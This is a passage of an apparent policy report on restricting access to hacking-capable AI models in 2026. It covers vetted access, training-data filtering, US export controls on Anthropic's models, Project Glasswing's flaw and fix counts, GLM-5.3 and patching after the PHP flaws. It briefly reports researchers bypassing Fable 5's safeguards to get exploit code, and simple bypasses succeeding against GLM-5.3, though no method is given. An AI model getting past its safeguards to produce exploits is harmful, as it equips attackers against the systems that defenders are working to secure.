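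In his scheme, a classifier assigns each answer to a risk category, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. He suggests starting with two categories. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need proof of affiliation. An outside company would check the user's work email address and ask the institution to confirm the affiliation. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. If the classifier was unsure of the category, the system would let the answer through and log it for review.

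The scheme depends on a classifier that can recognise the categories, and a small, fast one may miss content that a larger model can interpret. Wybitul's more speculative idea is to build the check into the model. During training, a small module would learn only from material in a risky field such as virology. Whenever the model used that module to answer a question, the system would check the user's credentials. Similar modules have shown promising results in small models, but he acknowledges the method needs testing in large ones.

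OpenAI already offers a simpler version for computer security, called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for whole teams, and researchers who need a less restricted model can apply separately. Approved users get fewer refusals on defensive work but must still follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. In April, OpenAI said it would extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer defensive requests.

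Requiring users to belong to an institution excludes independent researchers, who find many software flaws. An identity check lets them in, but verifying who someone is provides little evidence of why they want to use the model.

Neither check reveals intent. Aum Shinrikyo's companies could probably have passed one, and so could the scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. But an AI company, unlike a chemical supplier, can keep monitoring customers after the first sale and withdraw access from any who start to misuse the model.

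### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

All of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, because users who have the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer who plans to publish a model can instead try to keep it from learning dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. To save computation, they first searched for terms that suggested such content, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

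The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the dangerous material, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models whose safeguards were added after the original training.

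Filtering has a serious gap, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. An attacker who already had the right documents could get help understanding them. The experiment also used small models, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. Filtering would still restore part of the barrier that lack of expertise used to provide, because attackers would have to find the documents themselves and judge which ones to trust.

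The method suits biology because relatively few documents contain the most dangerous knowledge, and most users never need it. Virologists would lose something, but programmers and students of ordinary biology would lose very little. The method suits hacking less well because hacking is close to ordinary programming. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require recognising it first, so a developer who removed everything useful to hackers would also remove much of what helps a model write secure software.

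### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government also began to help decide who could use new models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

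Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review compulsory. A later draft had a 90-day window. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the final 30-day window as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

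Much of the order concerns fortification. It told agencies to speed up the defence of government computers and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Under this plan, early access gives selected defenders a head start, and any delay in public release is temporary.

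Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the government took a much more forceful step. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The main events took less than a month:

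- On 9 June, Anthropic released both models.
- On 12 June, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received the directive and then disabled both models for all customers.
- On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg, which saw the letter (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Business Standard).

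He cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

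In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown questioned whether these powers extended that far. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

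Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains why export controls fit cloud services badly. Legislators designed the controls for goods and information that cross borders, but a cloud model stays on American computers while people around the world use it.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow jailbreak that did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The tested models included Kimi K2.7,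 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which an American order to Anthropic could not affect.

If those tests are right, the suspension deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the behaviour that Amazon reported, so further work on the same weakness might have unlocked more. But Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new versions of its safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

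Defenders lost more. Glasswing's partners had received Mythos 5 specifically to find and fix flaws, and Anthropic had already restricted it to people it trusted. The approved American organisations went without it for two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners, including those abroad. The partners could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime, and nobody can say how many flaws they would have fixed with Mythos 5.

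After the episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak get a weaker model for some of their work.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has begun to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure.

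### Surveillance and the power to choose

Vetted access reduces the burden on defenders, but companies must learn more about their users. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that the policy has hurt it with customers. Wybitul proposes logging verified users' high-risk requests for audit, and lists privacy and unequal access among the drawbacks. Records of AI conversations can reveal far more than a record of a fertiliser purchase. A security firm, for example, may have to show the model a client's unfixed security flaws, and a thief who stole the records could use them to plan attacks.

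Rules based on nationality require still more checking. Many companies connect AI models to their own software, so a foreign employee can use a controlled model without logging in to it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such companies may have to find and control every indirect route to the model. A small firm might find it easier to stop using the model than to track which staff could reach it.

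Whoever approves the users gains power over them and over the companies that want their business. The executive order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that this should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (quoted in Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026).

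Officials could use this power to reward friends or punish critics. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could turn it against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the company had sued. This does not show that the export controls were retaliation, and the Commerce Department lifted them within three weeks, but retaliation is hard to rule out when officials give no reasons. The directive also put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary review, because they now knew that the government might shut down a model it disliked.

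Letting companies decide who gets access would also concentrate power. A developer that reserves its best model for selected partners decides which banks and software makers can repair their systems first, and it may favour its largest customers. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to detect, whether a company or an official decides.

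A time limit on restrictions would also help. If open-weight models match a closed model's cyber capabilities four to seven months later, attackers could download one of those instead, and restricting the closed model would lose most of its benefit. Without a time limit, lawful users would still lose access and privacy after that point.

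## How much time did restricting Claude Mythos Preview buy?

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. About twenty weeks later, anyone could download a model that nearly matched it at turning software flaws into working attacks. The defenders found thousands of flaws in that time, but far fewer are known to have been fixed. The case is the best test so far of using the adaptation buffer as Toner suggests, with a developer restricting access first and defenders fortifying in the meantime.

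### A model for defenders only

The programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

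Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It aimed to find and fix flaws in the most widely used software before attackers had a model as good.

By the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had already fixed both.

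Government testers also found the model unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier frontier models, at a time when cyber performance was already improving fast. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported in May that a newer version completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in six of ten attempts, and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

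Anthropic's forecast of when others would catch up was too vague to check because it gave no date. In April the company wrote that such capabilities would spread before long, and in May that many companies would soon have equally capable models. It also warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. Anthropic presumably did not expect its partners to finish that work before the restriction lost its effect.

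### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. The report gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A browser maker is well placed to act on such discoveries because it controls its own code and can send fixes to most users through automatic updates.

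Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

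Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers were overloaded, partly because other people had been sending them worthless AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

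Anthropic's public dashboard tracks open-source flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's first totals for reports and fixes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The August figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

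| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,600 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between May and November, maintainers fixed a little over 20 of these flaws a week, and the pace did not increase. The number reported but not fixed grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500, which would take nearly four years to clear at the same pace. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports will be false alarms and maintainers will decide that other flaws are not worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. The later totals also include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

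The counts are uncertain. Garrity found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws when the dashboard showed 421, though the ledger may have been incomplete. The table's August figure for reports also comes from that ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November after the company discovered that many of its reports were duplicates.

Claude also tended to overrate the danger. Garrity found that, among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also writes that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, confirmed one of the five flaws that Mythos Preview reported in it.

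None of these figures measures how many fixes have reached users. On the dashboard, "patched" means the project has released a fix, and Anthropic warns that people may not have installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The maintainers have fixed the library, but a device with the old version stays exposed until its manufacturer issues an update and someone installs it.

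Some repair work did not need the restricted model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. That is more than three times the number of open-source fixes on the dashboard in November. They could change the code themselves, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the GLM-5.2 model that AISI and CAISI had tested in the summer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards. It released the weights on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

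Z.ai had therefore also restricted access at first, but only briefly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic's standing policy of requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

GLM-5.3's licence lets people run the model on their own machines, retrain it and use it commercially, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. It requires a safety review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual turnover that want to offer the model as a service. That requirement might make a large cloud company more careful, but it does nothing about a criminal group, which would be too small for the rule to cover and unlikely to obey it anyway.

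Hardware is a bigger obstacle. According to KIberblick, running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions.

GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai's delay accounts for two weeks of that time. Some defenders had a longer head start, because many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

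### How close was the match?

Twenty weeks is the right figure only if GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic and dated 29 September, says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Its main comparison used ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

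Those are success rates of 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to about 6 in Mythos Preview's. The result is compatible with the two models being equally good, but also with Mythos Preview succeeding almost 50% more often.

Anthropic's other tests support the view that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. On a private benchmark, it took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all of those tasks. In another trial, it built a working exploit from previously unknown browser flaws in a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the maintainer. Simple methods of bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards worked in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude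 models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings. Z.ai is a competitor, and evidence that its free model is dangerous supports Anthropic's case for controlled access and for government testing of powerful models. The findings were also partly inconvenient for Anthropic, because customers could learn from them that they could download something close to a model Anthropic had charged for, although by September Anthropic had newer models to sell.

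CAISI reached a similar conclusion. On 17 September it described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, and put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber tests. The comparison included American models available only to vetted users. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The results differ for longer attacks. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on simulated operations in which each step depends on earlier ones. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests.

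Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark, according to figures collected by the website jc-aiwiki. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of its 13 scenarios, so its rate was at most 23%, even if it succeeded on every run of the other three. The two models may have faced different scenarios, so the gap is only suggestive.

Irregular also questioned how well GLM-5.3 would do on unfamiliar software. In a test of finding flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined relied partly on code the model recalled from training. Such recall would help less against a company's private software, which the model is unlikely to have seen.

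Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with competing models newer than Mythos Preview. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was behind both at exploiting flaws. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that the model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

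In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, which would make it comparable to those from January or February. By that measure, it had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. Twenty weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for building browser exploits, but probably too short for carrying out a long attack from start to finish.

### What attackers were missing

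The value of those weeks also depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models attackers could already use. The security expert Bruce Schneier denied that it was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the discovered flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

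Epoch AI examined the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on building exploits for them, since an attacker has to do both. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, and Epoch AI judged it a major advance in developing exploits.

The evidence that the model made a leap in finding flaws is weaker. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the review, its advantage there was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which could save reviewers a lot of time. The Glasswing partners who praised the model were not neutral, according to the same summary, because they had received free credits.

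Restricting Mythos Preview therefore denied attackers more help with exploiting flaws than with finding them. Opus 4.6 had already found flaws in Firefox, though far fewer than Mythos Preview did. A skilled exploit writer who wanted help searching code could have used an older model throughout the twenty weeks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a closed model, completed 26% of runs on Irregular's benchmark, only about three percentage points below Mythos Preview. An attacker who could get past the safeguards on such a model did not have to wait for GLM-5.3, and neither did a government with an equally capable model of its own.

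### If Anthropic had released it

We cannot know what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to every customer in April. The company said in May that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If that was right, attackers could have started using it immediately, and the restriction delayed them by up to twenty weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5, with its much stronger safeguards, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. If those safeguards worked, Anthropic needed to withhold the whole class of models only for the nine weeks it took to build the safeguards, which then protected people for the other eleven weeks. A developer that had the safeguards ready from the start could have given far more defenders access without helping attackers much.

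The restriction also hindered defenders outside Glasswing. A small software company could not use the model on its own code, even if it had staff ready to fix whatever the model found. Wider access would probably have led to more repairs like those business customers made with Opus 4.7. It would also have led to more reports for open-source maintainers who were already asking for fewer.

Withholding the model may also have slowed Anthropic's competitors, because they could not distil it. But they learned from the April announcement that such a model was possible and which tests to aim for. Anthropic also described in detail what the model had achieved, which gave companies trying to catch up more information.

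### Estimating the next interval

In April, a forecaster using past trends could have expected the head start to last much longer. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, and open-weight models trailed that trend by four to seven months, open-weight models would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. GLM-5.3 came close on ExploitBench in less than five months. AISI had warned in July that the lag it measured for earlier models could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

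GLM-5.3 would also have been hard to anticipate by watching for new giant training runs. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and that all the gains came from further training afterwards. Even so, its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% by Z.ai's own count. (Z.ai's percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's count of complete exploits.)

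How much time the next restriction buys will depend partly on whether other companies publish their weights or someone steals a model. It could buy less time if a competitor is already close when the developer announces the restriction. The result may not carry over to biology. Writing exploits is easier to train than a skill that needs laboratory tests, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works.

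Anthropic is keeping some restrictions. On 6 October it announced three levels of access to its most capable models for security professionals, and said that Glasswing members would move to one of them. Future restrictions may help defenders little unless repairs speed up. At the pace recorded between May and November, another twenty weeks would have added about 450 open-source fixes, a tenth of the backlog. In April, Anthropic offered 25 times as much in model credits as it gave to open-source organisations. Credits can help people write fixes as well as find flaws, but paying more maintainers and reviewers before the next restricted release might protect more software than extending the restriction by a month.

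## Can software be hardened as fast as AI finds its flaws?

AI helps defenders find and fix software flaws much faster, but the fixes still reach users slowly. Attackers can use similar AI models to exploit a flaw before its fix arrives, and in October 2026 they were attacking websites through newly discovered flaws days before a fix existed. Defenders may gain the advantage in the long run, because a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws to remove.

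### From discovery to installation

A flaw goes through five steps before a user is safe from it. Someone discovers it and reports it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers triage the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. A programmer then writes and tests a fix. The maintainers release the fix as an update, or patch. Finally, the owner of each computer installs the patch.

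AI has sped up discovery the most. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, describes flaws that automated tools mostly missed and elite researchers found by reasoning through source code. Mozilla says computers could not do this work a few months earlier and now excel at it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about dangers from AI, reported in a newsletter that Google's threat researchers found AI had doubled the number of flaws disclosed each month during 2026.

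This makes triage more important. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 by mid-November (CNA, 2026). Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. A company that could pick out those 1,363 in advance could safely leave the rest for later. But some exploitation goes unnoticed, and the 1.4% comes from a period when building a working exploit usually took scarce skill. If AI makes exploits easier to build, attackers may start using flaws that were not worth the effort before.

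AI can also write fixes, as the companies showed when they repaired their own code with Claude Opus 4.7. Testing is harder to speed up, because a fix can break something else. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Microsoft's September update caused some companies' remote connections to fail, and its October update left some users unable to switch a Windows security feature on or off.

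Installing patches is often the slowest step. Hendrycks and colleagues write that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave software unpatched for years or even decades. Some of these systems have to run without interruption. Others depend on software whose developer has gone out of business, or on equipment that works only with a particular old version. Google's Chrome browser has much less of this problem because it is updated frequently.

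Large technology companies can protect some of their customers, since anyone who uses Apple's devices or Google's servers benefits from those companies' security spending. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that many customers also run their own software and systems, which they must secure themselves.

Some software has no maintainer left to fix it. Help Net Security describes an abandoned application from 2014 that was still running on 2.5 million Windows devices and 300,000 Macs. It regularly checked for updates, so an attacker could have supplied a malicious one and taken over all those machines. Defenders noticed the program and removed it before that happened.

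Patching also creates a risk, because attackers can study a fix to learn where the flaw was and then attack computers that don't have the fix yet. The time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on users' machines is called the patch gap. This gap was less dangerous when only a few specialists could turn a fix into an exploit within days.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, published in June, tested whether AI had removed that protection. An N-day is a flaw that is already public. Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It built another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code. With their safeguards turned off, Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits. A real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid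 detection, all of which take time and money.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, the advantage may go to attackers at first and to defenders later. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reaches this conclusion by examining what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. It compares the defender to a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an invader can go through the gap.

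In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. They search independently, and the attacker gains only from flaws that the defender has missed, which security researchers call zero-days. The expected number of zero-days is

*min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N*

The number of zero-days an attacker holds is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share that the defender misses. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds one flaw, the attacker has about one zero-day. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when both find all 100.

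When attackers and defenders each find few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use almost every flaw they find. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued against defensive searching on similar grounds, saying that attackers were unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders removed. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree with him when little effort goes into searching, but not once defenders can find most of a program's flaws.

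An attacker often needs only one flaw, so the chance of having at least one can matter more than the average number. A toy model with invented numbers shows how hard it is to make that chance small. A program has 100 flaws, the attacker finds each with chance *a*, and the defender has removed each with chance *d*. If all these chances are independent, the attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability

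*1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^100*

| Attacker finds each flaw (*a*) | Defender has removed each flaw (*d*) | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | Under 10% |
| 99.9% | 89.9% (finds 99.9%, but only 90% of fixes are on the computer) | Almost 100% |

The defender's risk returns to its starting level only once both sides have gone from finding 1% of the flaws to finding 99%. To become much safer, the defender has to remove nearly all of the last 1%. Slow installation can cancel that gain completely, as the bottom row shows. Even if the computer had 99% of the fixes installed, the attacker would still have a usable flaw about two times in three.

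The bottom row assumes that every computer lacks about a tenth of the fixes. If instead nine computers in ten had every fix and the tenth had none, the attacker would have less than a 10% chance against each of the nine and would almost certainly get into the tenth. Most owners would be much safer, though a worm like WannaCry could still spread among the unpatched machines.

These results assume, among other things, that the two sides discover flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might make that more common. A developer could run the same model that attackers use and fix the flaws it found before releasing the program. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

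Their model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, whereas real companies change their code all the time. Defenders gain a decisive advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The model counts only zero-days, so it leaves out the patch gap, in which attackers use flaws the defender has already found.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of conflict either. As both sides fire more missiles in an attack on a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the attacker to keep gaining, because the defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors. Software is more promising for defenders because a developer can fix a flaw once for every user. An organisation that cannot install the fixes is more like the ship, because it never closes all the gaps.

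Mozilla expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long run. It accepts that attackers have had the advantage until now, because they could spend months of human effort finding one flaw that no automated tool would catch. Attackers lose that advantage if machines can find every flaw that people can. Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", and that it had seen no type of flaw that humans could find but Mythos Preview could not. But Mozilla can update its users' browsers directly, so its experience is a better guide for browser makers than for hospitals or power companies.

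### The PHP flaws and Black October

On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP announced an emergency update for two critical flaws, and they released it the next day. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server, steal people's data or put malicious links on trusted sites.

At least two groups had used AI to find the flaws. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi who works on formal verification and security, says they were Calif, which used OpenAI's models, and Google's Wiz, which used in-house models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work. The separate discoveries are some evidence that AI tools lead different people to the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought they might.

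The fixes came too late to prevent the first attacks, which Help Net Security reports began several days earlier. Details of the flaws also leaked early, and on the same day OpenAI posted that it had found critical flaws in PHP, so the news reached far more people. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards. These figures do not show how many websites attackers got into.

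The later steps depended heavily on people. Volunteers did much of the repair work. The official fixes did not cover older versions of PHP, and Ondřej Surý, a Czech programmer, helped provide updates for those. Website owners then had to replace the software and restart their servers, because a running server would keep the old code in memory. The US National Security Agency urged them to install the fixes immediately or take their sites offline until they could. Many sites, including some government sites, went offline as a precaution.

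Security workers called the month "Black October", and PHP was only part of the reason. GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating. According to the Center for AI Safety, Reuters reported that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Microsoft described another hacker who had automated attacks on hundreds of organisations.

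Microsoft's regular October update fixed 1,407 flaws, more than any previous update. The company rated 78 of them critical and knew of attacks using only one. Claude apparently helped find many of the October flaws. The security company Qualys counted over 1,200 more fixes in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. This is partly good news, because Microsoft removed more than 2,600 flaws in two months, apparently before attackers had used most of them. But companies had to install all those changes on computers their staff were using.

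In November, disruptions affected people's work, travel and access to their bank accounts. The causes were still unclear on 18 November, but CNA reported that day that security experts and American officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, said emergency patches were going into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

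If the experts are right, defenders now face a harder version of the choice hospitals faced before WannaCry, with more patches to test and less time to do it. Better triage would help. If attackers are likely to use only a small share of the flaws, a company could rush the fixes for those and test the rest properly.

### Six Firefox releases

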